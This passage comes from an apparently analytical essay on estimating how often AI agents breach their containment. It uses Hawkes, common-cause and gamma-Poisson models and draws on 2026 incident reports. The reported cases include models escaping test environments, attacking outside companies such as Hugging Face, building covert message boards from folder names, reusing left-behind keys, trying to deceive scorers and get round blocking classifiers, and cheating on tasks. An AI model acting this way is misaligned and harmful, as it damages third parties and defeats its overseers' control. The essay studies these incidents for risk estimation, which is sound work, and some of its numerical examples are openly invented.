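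Some automated counts could serve the same purpose for AI. The public registry that removed Claude Mythos 5's malicious package did so without knowing that an AI model had published it, and without relying on any company to disclose the incident. If the registry kept its detection rules constant, the number of packages it removed each month would show whether such attacks had become more common. The count would also include attacks by people, so someone would still have to identify those by AI agents acting outside their limits.

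### A model in which reports trigger reports

A Hawkes process, named after the statistician Alan Hawkes, is a model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. Seismologists use a version of it for earthquakes and their aftershocks. Applied to reports, it gives the expected number per day at time t as:

h(t) = μ + Σ kβe^(−β(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the background rate at which reports would arrive if none triggered others. The sum adds the effect of every earlier report, where tᵢ is the date of report i. Each report directly triggers an average of k others, and β determines how quickly its effect fades. If k is 0.6 and the triggered reports arrive after an average of 30 days, a new report at first adds 0.6 / 30, or 0.02, to the expected number per day. That effect halves about every three weeks.

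Triggered reports can trigger others in turn. One original report leads to 0.6 more on average, those lead to 0.36 more, and so on. Each original report therefore accounts for 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 reports on average, including itself, so ten reports amount to about four independent ones. The last column of the table assumes that triggered reports arrive in the same month as the original.

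| Reports triggered by each report (k) | Total reports per original | Originals behind ten reports | Chance of eight or more reports in a month that averages four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 7 | 11% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 4 | 16% |

Counting ten reports as four independent events may still overstate how much they reveal about the background rate. The number of reports that follow an original varies from none to a long chain, so ten reports could come from eight originals or from one. When k is 0.6, the variance of the total number of reports over a long period is 6.25 times what it would be if the reports were independent. An estimate of the background rate based on ten such reports is therefore about as uncertain as one based on 1.6 independent events.

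Estimating k from the 2026 disclosures would be difficult because Bouke's list has only 22 of them, and a change in the background rate can look the same as contagion. If several companies began testing more powerful agents in the same month, their reports would arrive close together, and a Hawkes model fitted to them could wrongly indicate that the reports had triggered one another.

Tracing the reasons for each disclosure is more reliable. In a Hawkes process, k is also the long-run share of reports that an earlier report triggered. Five of the 17 disclosures from July to September (29%) came from look-back searches that can be traced to the Hugging Face incident. Google's and Meta's disclosures may also have followed from the publicity. Including them would raise the share to 41% and leave ten disclosures that no earlier report triggered.

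Ten is still far more than the one disclosure per quarter in the first half of the year. For contagion alone to explain the difference, 16 of the 17 would have to trace back to an earlier report. At least two did not, because Hugging Face and the UK AI Security Institute each detected an incident through their own security monitoring. Contagion probably accounts for a substantial part of the summer's reports, but far too few links are known to attribute nearly all of them to it.

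This discount applies only to counts by report date. A forecaster who counts incidents by event date should not remove 60% of them just because their disclosures were linked.

### When incidents trigger incidents

A break-in can also make further break-ins more likely. OpenAI's agents shared their methods on an improvised message board, so many agents could quickly use an attack that one had discovered. Agents could also learn from files left by earlier agents, or from a published description of a successful method. Matias and Zhang cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers, in which publicly available AI models powered a computer worm that adapted its strategy as it spread between devices.

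The Hawkes formula also describes this process if tᵢ is the date of an incident instead of a report. The burst is weaker evidence of danger than it seems if reports are triggering other reports, but the forecaster should be more worried if incidents are triggering other incidents, because one lapse can then grow into something that operators struggle to stop.

The value of k matters most when it is close to 1. If each incident triggers 0.6 others on average, the average chain contains 2.5 incidents, and if each triggers 0.9, it contains ten. At 1 or above, the average chain length in the model has no limit. Chains of reports eventually end because companies have only so many old incidents to disclose, but a worm can keep spreading as long as it finds vulnerable machines and nobody stops it.

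Event dates help distinguish reporting contagion from incidents that trigger one another. Reporting contagion makes report dates cluster but doesn't affect when the incidents happened. The eight disclosures of September 2026 fit this pattern, since the incidents behind them were spread over ten months. If incidents trigger one another, the event dates cluster too. The attack on Hugging Face may have spread this way, but Bouke's list counts it as one incident, so an analyst would need the agents' logs to see how one action led to the next.

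A single configuration error could cause several incidents in the same week, so clustered dates alone don't show that one incident triggered another. Contagion requires a route from the earlier incident to the later one, such as a message, a shared file or a published exploit. The three Anthropic incidents between April and July have no known such route, but they shared a supplier and an open internet connection.

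## Testing whether the incidents share a cause, and whether it has been fixed

When several incidents share a fault, fixing it should prevent similar incidents. How much the fix should lower the forecast depends on what it changes. Closing an open internet connection stops a model from reaching outside systems by that route, but the model remains just as likely to attack any systems it can still reach.

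### How engineers model shared faults

Engineers protect dangerous equipment with several barriers, so that an accident requires all of them to fail. In a common-cause failure, one fault disables several barriers at once, as when a flood reaches both of a power station's backup generators. The beta-factor model assumes that a fixed share of each barrier's failures, written β, disables all the barriers together, and that the other failures are independent. (This β is unrelated to the one in the Hawkes formula.) If each of two barriers fails with probability p:

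chance that both fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose a test environment has a network block and a monitor, and each fails in 1 of every 1,000 runs. The last column of the table adds a third barrier with the same failure rate.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two barriers fail together | Three barriers fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
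| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |

If a tenth of failures have a common cause, two barriers fail together about 100 times as often as independent barriers would, and adding a third barrier barely helps.

In Anthropic's tests, too, one misunderstanding may have caused three seemingly separate barriers to fail. According to Anthropic, a misunderstanding with its supplier, Irregular, left the internet connection open while Claude's prompt said there was none. This removed the network barrier and made real targets look simulated, which weakened the model's own judgement. Claude Mythos 5's written claim that it was in a simulation would then have misled the offline monitor as well.

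### How many independent incidents there were

Anthropic's four incidents took place in seven runs, all in environments that Irregular had built and with internet access left open. Anthropic later found that the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got out by the same route as the internal research model. The Google and Meta cases also arose in Irregular's tests. In a statement quoted on Willison's blog, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular.

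Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that the later disclosures concern the issue first made public on July 30 and "are not materially separate incidents". It traces the issue to one scenario, in which a fictional company's name matched a real web domain that several customers' models then attacked. Irregular has an obvious interest in a low incident count, and its explanation doesn't cover every incident, because Anthropic's first three each involved a different scenario. But Bouke also lists confusion with a real target among the causes of the Opus 4.7, Gemini and Muse Spark cases.

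Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) and OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) both name OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as companies whose models got out during Irregular's tests. The Hugging Face attack should not be grouped with these incidents, because OpenAI ran the tests that led to it on its own infrastructure.

The cases from Irregular's tests can therefore count as 11 runs or intrusions (seven at Anthropic, three at Google and one at Meta), as six entries on Bouke's list, or as one supplier with an open connection. Statisticians have a formula for the positions in between. If n observations have an average correlation of ρ with one another, an average based on them is as uncertain as one based on this many independent observations:

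effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Average correlation (ρ) | Effective number from 11 runs or intrusions | Effective number from 6 entries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Whether the forecaster counts runs or entries makes little difference at a correlation of 0.5 or more, because either count is equivalent to fewer than two independent observations.

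How correlated the cases are depends on what the forecaster wants to know. One supplier built all the test environments, so the cases are close to a single observation of how often such environments are connected to the internet by mistake. They provide more evidence about how models behave once they find such a connection, because four Claude models, Gemini and Muse Spark all entered real systems. These observations are not fully independent, though, because several of the models attacked the same poorly protected site, which Irregular says most frontier models would have found easy to exploit.

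Chance remains a poor explanation for the burst after these cases are merged. Only three of the six entries have a known month between April and July, so counting those three as one reduces the cluster on Bouke's list from 13 events to 11. At the earlier rate of 0.4 events a month, the chance of a cluster that large would be less than 1 in 10,000. If the earlier rate was 0.87 a month, the top of its range, the chance would be about 2%.

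Forecasters can also attribute too many incidents to one cause. ComplexDiscovery objects to treating the summer's disclosures as one repeated failure, because the controls failed in different ways. OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown software flaw, while a misconfiguration gave Anthropic's and Meta's models access to the internet. At the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, an overly broad list of permitted sites let the Kimi K3 model fetch benchmark answers from GitHub, a code-sharing site. Fixing Irregular's environments would not have prevented the OpenAI or Moonshot incidents.

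### Whether the agent tries and whether the barrier holds

An agent escapes its limits only if it tries to overstep them and the environment lets the attempt succeed. Bouke writes the chance of an escape at each step of a task as:

e = a × b

Here a is the chance that the agent tries something outside its limits, and b is the chance that such an attempt succeeds. If an agent tries at 10% of steps and 5% of its attempts succeed, the chance of escape, e, is 0.5%. Halving either a or b halves e.

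Both a and b depend on the model and its environment. An agent that meets a blocked route may try harder or give up, so a depends partly on the barriers. A more skilful agent chooses attempts that are more likely to work, so b depends partly on the agent.

In 19 of the 22 incidents, Bouke found open internet access in an environment meant to be isolated. The three exceptions were two designed experiments and the deletion of a production database. This suggests that weak barriers are a very common factor, but "open access" includes both connections that someone left open and ones that agents forced open. The figure also doesn't show how much open access raises the risk, because nobody has counted the runs in which a model had open access and behaved well.

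Incident reports reveal even less about a, how often agents make attempts. Investigators usually write them after an attempt succeeds, and rarely count the failed attempts before it. The same number of incidents could come from agents that tried constantly against strong barriers or from agents that seldom tried against weak ones.

Experiments can measure both how often a model attempts prohibited actions and how often it succeeds. Bouke cites one by Yu, Carroll and Bentley in which a model attempted such actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%, so about half of the runs with an attempt ended in success. In another evaluation, a model attempted them in 23 of 25 runs but succeeded in only three. The second model succeeded much less often, although it tried at least as often.

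Long tasks can cancel the benefit of a stronger barrier. With e at 0.5% per step, an agent that never gives up has a 39% chance of escaping within 100 steps. Cutting b to a tenth of its old value lowers this to 5%, but if the agent then works for 1,000 steps, the chance returns to 39%. If the agent is also taught to stop, so that it has a 1% chance of giving up at each step, the lower b keeps its chance of ever escaping below 5%, however long the task.

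OpenAI's data fit this pattern. Its agents joined the improvised message board more often when they were set to a higher reasoning effort. Bouke estimates from OpenAI's chart that the rate was about zero at the three lowest settings and about 7% at the highest.

### Impossible tasks and the ratio of 47

Impossible tasks seem to have made OpenAI's agents much more likely to overstep their limits. The evaluation they were taking, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, and OpenAI reports that no model has solved 198 of them. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

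Bouke turns these figures into a ratio. Let D be the number of tasks discussed on the board. The share of never-solved tasks that agents discussed is then 0.93D / 198, and the share of the other 700 tasks is 0.07D / 700. Dividing the first by the second removes D:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

A never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had solved. This assumes that both of OpenAI's percentages refer to the same 898 tasks. The 93% figure is rounded, so the true value could be anywhere from 92.5% to 93.5%, which would put the ratio between about 44 and 51.

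The ratio is per task rather than per attempt, and agents probably spent longer on tasks they couldn't solve. If they made ten times as many attempts on those tasks, the difference per attempt would be less than fivefold. The ratio also measures discussion on an unauthorised channel, which is much milder than breaking into a company. For both reasons, we can't conclude from it that an impossible task makes a break-in 47 times as likely.

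Impossible tasks may be a shared cause of incidents at OpenAI and elsewhere. Bouke classifies the task as impossible within the permitted limits in six of the 22 incidents, including three of Anthropic's. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, a faulty prompt led an agent to treat a solvable task as impossible. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for open internet access, because nine reports don't give enough information to judge, and a second reader agreed with Bouke's classification only 55% of the time.

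Removing the known impossible tasks from evaluations should lower a, but new impossible tasks will keep appearing. In May, an OpenAI agent tried to get around its network controls because a spreadsheet task relied on online files it couldn't open. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its own task impossible by accidentally cutting off the target machine. Agents doing ordinary work will also run into broken links and expired passwords.

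### How much credit a repair deserves

OpenAI's experience in July is a warning against assuming that a repair has fully worked. On June 26, agents had gained administrator access by exploiting a flaw in the service that supplied their software packages. After heavy use by agents crashed the service on July 4, OpenAI removed a shared login, blocked the vulnerable routes and restricted the requests that agents could make. It restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

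Within two days, agents had built a new message board out of folder names and used a different flaw to reach the internet. The repair had lowered b for the old routes but left a unchanged, so the agents kept looking for new ones. On July 19, agents running another model found key material that earlier agents had left in the service and used it to regain administrator access.

A forecaster can write the effect of a repair on the near-miss rate as:

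new rate = old rate × (1 − s × f)

Here s is the share of near misses that came from the repaired fault, and f, which engineers call the fix effectiveness factor, is the share of those that the repair prevents, after allowing for agents that find another way. Six of Bouke's 22 entries came from Irregular's tests, so s is about 27%. Even a perfect repair there would lower the rate of events like those on the list by only about a quarter, and if f is 70%, the reduction is 19%. The reduction would be larger for break-ins alone, because these six cases make up a larger share of them.

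The value of f depends on how a model reacts when something stops it. Anthropic replayed parts of its incidents with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Mythos 5 often tried to get around the blocks, though only in simple ways, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company. Closing a route should therefore prevent more incidents with Opus 4.7 than with Mythos 5.

Reliability growth models estimate how quickly a system improves as engineers find and repair its faults. The best known is the Crow-AMSAA model, which Larry Crow developed for the US Army in the 1970s. It assumes that the expected number of failures after N units of testing is:

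expected failures = cN^g

The constant c sets the scale, and g shows the trend. Failures arrive at a steady rate if g is 1, become rarer if g is below 1, and more frequent if g is above 1. The current failure rate is g times the average rate so far.

Suppose a developer does 100,000 runs, repairs each fault as it appears, and has near misses after 2,000, 9,000, 30,000 and 70,000 runs. The gaps are getting longer, and the standard estimate of g is 0.51. The average rate is 1 in 25,000 runs, while the estimated current rate is about 1 in 49,000. But the 95% interval for g is 0.14 to 1.11, so the data are also consistent with no improvement.

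In the model, a repair lowers the estimated failure rate only if failures become rarer in testing. A developer that instead deleted each incident from the record once someone had repaired its cause would always estimate its failure rate at zero, even after a hundred incidents. It would also be ignoring faults that nobody has found yet and any new ones that the repairs introduce.

Showing that a repair worked takes many runs when incidents are rare. Anthropic's first search found about one incident per 47,000 runs. If a repair had no effect, the developer would still have a 65% chance of seeing no incidents in the next 20,000 runs. That chance falls to 5% only at about 141,000 runs, roughly as many as the first search covered. Those runs must also resemble the earlier ones and be searched as thoroughly.

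Growth models assume that engineers are gradually improving one system, but developers replace their AI models every few months. A new AI model can bring back a problem that seemed to be shrinking.

### Whether newer models are less likely to try

Anthropic built simulated versions of the summer's incidents and tested eight models on them. In one scenario, a model had to find hidden data that it could reach only by leaving the permitted area. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model took an action such as breaking into an outside system, planting malicious software or deceiving a person. Another scenario measured how often models tried to leave a test environment during ordinary technical work, such as software engineering.

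| Claude model | Severely harmful actions | Attempts to get out |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5, but they did not improve on Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7. A forecaster who had seen only those two older models would not have expected Mythos 5 to do so badly. Opus 4.7 took such actions less often than either of the newest models, yet it attacked a real company in four runs. The results for attempts to get out are more encouraging, with the two newest models scoring lowest.

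Anthropic warns against treating these percentages as rates for real use, because an AI system ran each simulation and tried to draw out bad behaviour, and because Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in practice. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model correctly believed that the situation was fake in some way. Models might be more careful with targets they believed were real, although Mythos 5 had also convinced itself that the real internet was simulated.

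The comparison between models is more useful than the percentages. Replacing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 cut severely harmful actions by about 60% in one scenario and eliminated attempts to get out in the other. A forecaster could reasonably lower *a* for this change, but by less than the simulated results suggest, because Anthropic doubts that the simulations rank its models precisely.

### Anthropic's change of diagnosis

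In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mostly to b, diagnosing them as operational failure. If that was right, sealing the environments would remove most of the danger. In September, it attributed them partly to a, diagnosing recklessness and biased reasoning in which the models read the evidence in ways that favoured continuing with the task.

The July diagnosis relied heavily on the models' written explanations, and Anthropic now says it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from them. Anthropic later reran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, until that evidence became unmistakable. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the earlier part of the run, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

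Opus 4.7 responded more to prohibitions than to evidence that the company was real. It took some action against the company's system in about 69% of reruns, and in 67% after Anthropic added a record showing that the business was genuine. The figure fell to 23% when a notice on the system prohibited access, and to zero when the operator's instructions prohibited it. The original prompts had not defined which systems were off limits, so clearer instructions might have prevented this incident even with the connection open.

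Training can also lower a. While developing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained one version on tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that it was stuck. It released a version trained without those tasks, partly because staff found that version more usable, and now considers the choice a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on a wider range of such tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

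Both diagnoses are partly right. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated, and the models did attack real systems when they got the chance. The revision matters most to a forecaster who had expected the repair to prevent most similar incidents because of the July diagnosis. Suppose the forecaster had expected sealed environments to prevent 95% of similar incidents and now expects 70%. The expected number of remaining incidents rises sixfold, from 5% of the old total to 30%.

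OpenAI changed its view in the same direction. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first understood the attack mainly as a security problem and later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

### Whether the Hugging Face attack was a one-off

OpenAI's technical report calls the attack an "outlier scenario" that required "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The company lists three factors: impossible tasks, models that kept working for a long time, and messages that drew other agents in. Michele Catasta, president of the software company Replit, told Forlini (2026) that what looks like an outlier now might become much more common. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) thinks the attack is unlikely to be the last if the industry fails to learn from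 it. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

Some evidence supports OpenAI's view. The company has shut down the research model that did most of the damage, and in preliminary tests the instructions and software it uses for customers cut attacks on infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. When Anthropic recreated a simpler version of the incident, none of its released models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. But a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat on tasks attacked it in 38% of runs. OpenAI found that cheating had increased during the training that produced its research model, so other models trained in a similar way might behave the same way.

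The three ingredients were not rare at OpenAI. More than a fifth of the tasks had never been solved, the company had trained the model to be persistent, and agents had been leaving each other messages since May. The ingredients were also connected, because agents with impossible tasks kept searching and found the message board. If each ingredient had an independent 10% chance of occurring, all three would coincide 0.1% of the time. If the chance of an impossible task stayed at 10%, but such a task raised the chance of each of the other two to 50%, all three would coincide 2.5% of the time, or 25 times as often.

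Removing impossible tasks might not have ended the attack once it was under way. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers. But the agents wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained those answers, so they kept looking for ways to deceive it. Agents also joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned task, so the clear limits that stopped Opus 4.7 may not have stopped them.

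An attack by hundreds of agents on one company may well remain unusual, but agents have coordinated without permission in other cases. Seven of Bouke's 22 incidents involved several agents, and in all seven the agents used a channel that nobody had meant to provide. At least three of the seven involved OpenAI's agents, so changes to OpenAI's training might prevent some future cases. Changes at OpenAI would not have prevented another of the seven, the UK AI Security Institute's incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions.

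## Revising the near-miss rate

A forecaster who has checked for chance, harder searching, contagion and shared faults will usually still be unsure which of them caused a burst, but must revise the forecast anyway. One way is to estimate the near-miss rate under each explanation and average the estimates, giving more weight to explanations that fit the evidence better. The worked example in this section uses invented numbers to keep the arithmetic short.

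### The gamma-Poisson update

Suppose AI developers disclosed six near misses in the past twelve months. The underlying rate of reports could be higher or lower than the observed 0.5 a month. The gamma distribution is a convenient way to describe this uncertainty because we can read its two parameters as a number of reports, y₀, and a length of time, T₀. Here y₀ is 6 and T₀ is 12 months. The distribution's mean is y₀ / T₀, or 0.5 reports a month, and 95% of its probability lies between 0.18 and 0.97.

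If reports follow a Poisson process, updating a gamma distribution takes only addition. After y₁ more reports in T₁ more months, the result is another gamma distribution, with this mean:

new mean = (y₀ + y₁) / (T₀ + T₁)

A forecaster without a year of records can express a judgement in the same form, as a count over a period of time. *Ratio of counts vs ratio of rates in Poisson processes* (2020) uses the example of a believed rate of 5 per second, with a standard deviation of 2. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation and squaring gives a count of 6.25, and dividing the mean by the square of the standard deviation gives a time of 1.25 seconds. Similarly, a believed rate of 0.5 reports a month, with a standard deviation of 0.2, is equivalent to 6.25 reports in 12.5 months, which is almost the same as the year of records.

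Now six more reports arrive in three months. The naive update gives 12 / 15 = 0.8 reports a month, a rise of 60%. It assumes that the amount of activity and the chance of noticing a near miss were the same in the three recent months as in the twelve before them.

### Correcting for activity and detection

Suppose instead that AI agents now do twice as much work and the detection probability, d, has risen from 0.3 to 0.6. Developers disclose everything they notice, so the reporting probability, r, is 1. Each recent month offers twice as many opportunities for a near miss, and staff are twice as likely to notice each one. The three recent months therefore count as 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 old months, and the update gives 12 / 24 = 0.5, so the near-miss rate per unit of activity is unchanged.

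With d at 0.3, a record of 0.5 reports a month meant there were about 1.7 near misses a month. Activity has since doubled, so there are now about 3.3. Someone who had treated the reports as a complete count would have estimated 0.5 near misses a month, and should now raise that estimate to about 3.3.

Attributing the rise to better detection is therefore only partly reassuring, because it removes the upward trend but raises the estimate of the underlying rate. If detection doubled, the old detection probability d was at most 0.5, so at least half of all near misses used to go unnoticed.

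The correction depends on how much detection improved. In each row of this table, activity has doubled and d was 0.3 before the burst.

| Detection probability now | Old months that the three months count as | Updated mean, in reports per old month | Recent near-miss rate compared with before | Near misses a month now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 | 0.67 | 2 times | 6.7 |
| 0.45 | 9 | 0.57 | 1.3 times | 4.4 |
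| 0.6 | 12 | 0.50 | Unchanged | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 0.40 | 0.67 times | 2.2 |

The same six reports can mean that the near-miss rate has doubled or that it has fallen by a third, depending on how much activity produced them. An error in measuring activity can therefore distort the estimated rate just as much. Anthropic reports that the runs in its four incidents each involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. If evaluation runs are getting longer, a count of runs understates the growth in exposure. For example, if the number of runs doubles and each lasts twice as long, agent-hours quadruple.

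### What the count rules out

At the old rate, we would expect 1.5 reports in three months, and the probability of exactly six would be 0.0035. If the near-miss rate had quadrupled, we would expect six reports, and the probability of exactly six would be 0.16. The probability would be the same if activity and detection had each doubled, because we would again expect six.

Six reports are thus about 45 times as probable under either explanation as under no change, but they don't help distinguish between the two. The ratio of 45 is too high because it was calculated as if the old rate were exactly 0.5. Allowing for uncertainty in that rate raises the probability under no change to 0.0078 and lowers the probability under each explanation to 0.11, which reduces the ratio to about 15.

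### Averaging over the explanations

To go further, the forecaster needs evidence other than the count. A fourth explanation, in which one shared fault added 4.5 expected reports to the usual 1.5 over the three months, also predicts six.

The first row of the next table shows the weight the forecaster gave each explanation before the burst. The other rows show invented likelihood ratios, measured against a quadrupled near-miss rate.

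| Evidence | Nothing changed | Near-miss rate quadrupled | Activity and detection doubled | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 40% | 15% | 30% | 15% |
| Six reports in three months | 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All six incidents happened in those months | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ordinary agent errors, found by the same monitors, rose fourfold | 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| The new near misses are as severe as the old ones | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
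| Three of the six happened in one test environment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Final weight | 1% | 12% | 50% | 37% |

Harder searching usually turns up some older incidents and many milder ones, so the dates and severity of these incidents are both evidence against it as the explanation for the cluster. The comparison series is strong evidence for it, because ordinary errors rose fourfold, as we would expect if activity and detection had each doubled. The shared test environment is evidence for a shared fault.

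Multiplying down the columns gives about 0.9, 15, 60 and 45, and dividing each by their total gives the final weights. Chance now has a weight of less than 1%, and allowing for uncertainty in the old rate would raise it to only about 2%.

Each explanation also implies a forecast. If there was a shared fault, it was causing about five extra near misses a month, including the 70% that staff didn't notice. If the developer has repaired the fault and the forecaster expects the repair to prevent 80% of these extra near misses, one a month would remain, on top of the usual 1.7.

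| Explanation | Weight | Near-miss rate compared with before | Near misses a month | Reports a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 1% | 1 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Near-miss rate quadrupled | 12% | 4 | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| Activity and detection doubled | 50% | 1 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| One shared fault, since repaired | 37% | 1.6 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Weighted average | | 1.6 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

The forecaster should expect about 3.5 near misses a month, twice as many as before the burst. The rate per unit of activity rises by 60% on average. The naive update also gave 60%, but only by coincidence, because it ignored the other evidence.

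The starting weights are a matter of judgement, so it helps to test others. Starting with 30% on a higher near-miss rate and 15% on more activity and detection, instead of the reverse, would give an average of 4.0 near misses a month. People who disagree about the cause can therefore reach fairly similar forecasts.

Few organisations publish a revision in this form. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its broad estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" in August, citing the recent cybersecurity incidents. Outsiders can see the direction of that change but not its size. They also can't see how much of it depended on Anthropic's diagnosis at the time, which the company revised the following month.

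### When the detection probability is a guess

The example assumed that d was 0.3 before the burst. Estimates of d are often little better than guesses, and the forecast of near misses is inversely proportional to d.

| Detection probability before the burst | Near misses a month before | Near misses a month after, averaged over explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 10.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
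| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.1 |

The forecast doubles in every row, so a forecaster can be fairly confident about the relative change while knowing little about the level, but only if the evidence about how much d changed is sound. Anyone who needs the level, for example to estimate how many chances there are for a control failure, has to use the full range in later calculations.

Replacing the range with its midpoint makes the forecast too low, because low values of d raise the estimate more than high values lower it. If 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 are equally likely, the expected rate of near misses before the burst is about 2.6 a month, compared with 1.7 if d is exactly 0.3. Brennan and colleagues describe a standard model that accounts for this by putting a gamma distribution on the true rate and a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, on the probability that an event enters the record. The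 result still depends heavily on which beta distribution the analyst chooses.

### Pooling laboratories

One laboratory may have too few near misses to estimate a rate. Combining data from all laboratories gives a larger sample but assumes that they have the same rate. A hierarchical model lets the rates differ but assumes they come from a common distribution. It estimates that distribution from all the laboratories' data, then uses it as the starting point when updating each laboratory's rate with that laboratory's own data. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

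Nuclear engineers have used the method for decades. Kelly and Atwood (2008), in *Bayesian Modeling of Population Variability*, applied it to 23 sources of data on how often nuclear plants lost their outside power supply. The fitted gamma distribution had a count of 2.1 and a time of 23 years, for an average of 0.09 losses a year. Adding each source's own data to these numbers gives its estimate:

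| Losses of power | Years of data | Rate from the source's own data | Rate after partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21.5 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 3.9 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 24.0 | 0 | 0.04 |

The first two sources have nearly the same rate, but the second has only four years of data, so its estimate moves much closer to the average. The third source no longer appears perfectly safe. The same adjustment should apply to an AI laboratory with a short record and no incidents.

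Researchers already use partial pooling in AI evaluations. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) finds that it gives more stable estimates than complete pooling or no pooling, particularly when some items have much more data than others. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an existing tool, HiBayES, that fits hierarchical Poisson models to evaluation results, but criticizes the tool for starting from priors that carry almost no information.

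That objection matters more when the sources differ widely, as a second example from Kelly and Atwood shows. They used data on digital control equipment whose failure rates varied by orders of magnitude. With a gamma distribution for the variation between sources, the average rate was 0.09. With a very vague prior and a lognormal distribution, which has a longer upper tail, the average was 1.1, twelve times as high. The medians were close (0.011 and 0.007), as were the 95th percentiles (0.43 and 0.55).

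Kelly and Atwood suggest that the median may be more representative in such cases. The median describes a typical laboratory better, but a forecast of the industry's total needs the mean, which is unstable. AI near misses look more like the control equipment than the power supplies, since the rate in the UK AI Security Institute's tests was nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's. A forecaster should try several distributions and publish the range of results.

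A single gamma distribution can also hide an unusually dangerous laboratory by pulling its estimated rate towards the average. Drug regulators face the same problem when one suspected side effect among thousands is real. *Advances in Ontology-Based Mining of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2025) describes a common solution, a mixture of two gamma distributions, which lets each drug belong to either of two groups. Suppose a laboratory reports six near misses in three months. Laboratories usually average 0.5 a month, and the forecaster represents this with a gamma distribution equivalent to two reports in four months. Partial pooling lowers this laboratory's estimated rate from 2.0 to 1.1 a month. If, before seeing these reports, the forecaster allows a 10% chance that the laboratory belongs to a riskier group that averages two a month, with a distribution equivalent to two reports in one month, the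 estimate is 1.5 a month.

All of this requires laboratories to count the same thing, and Sidhu and colleagues note that analysis across many incidents needs a common taxonomy and reporting system. Measures of exposure are also inconsistent. In 102 evaluations of agent safety, Bouke found 17 different units for an attempt, from a single tool call to a minute of running time, and warns that rates in these different units are not comparable. The model would also need a level for suppliers, because Anthropic, Google and Meta all had incidents in tests supplied by Irregular. For now, anyone pooling the 2026 break-ins across laboratories would have to make up most of the denominators.

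### Finding when the rate changed

The worked example compared twelve old months with three new ones, which assumed the forecaster knew when the rate had changed. A changepoint model estimates the timing from the data. It divides the record into segments, each with its own rate, and compares how well different divisions fit the counts.

For a segment with y reports in time T, *Generalized Hierarchical Bayesian Segmentation* (2026) gives the probability of the data, apart from a factor that cancels in the comparison, as:

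T₀^y₀ × Γ(y₀ + y) / (Γ(y₀) × (T₀ + T)^(y₀ + y))

Here y₀ and T₀ describe the forecaster's prior for any segment's rate, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. With a weak prior worth one report in two months, two segments explain the counts in the invented example 2.6 times as well as one. If the last three months count as twelve, one segment explains them about twice as well as two, so the evidence no longer favors a change.

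The ratio of 2.6 is much lower than the earlier 45 because this model spreads prior probability over every possible rate instead of fixing the new rate at four times the old one. The ratio would be lower still if the model also had to estimate the date of the change.

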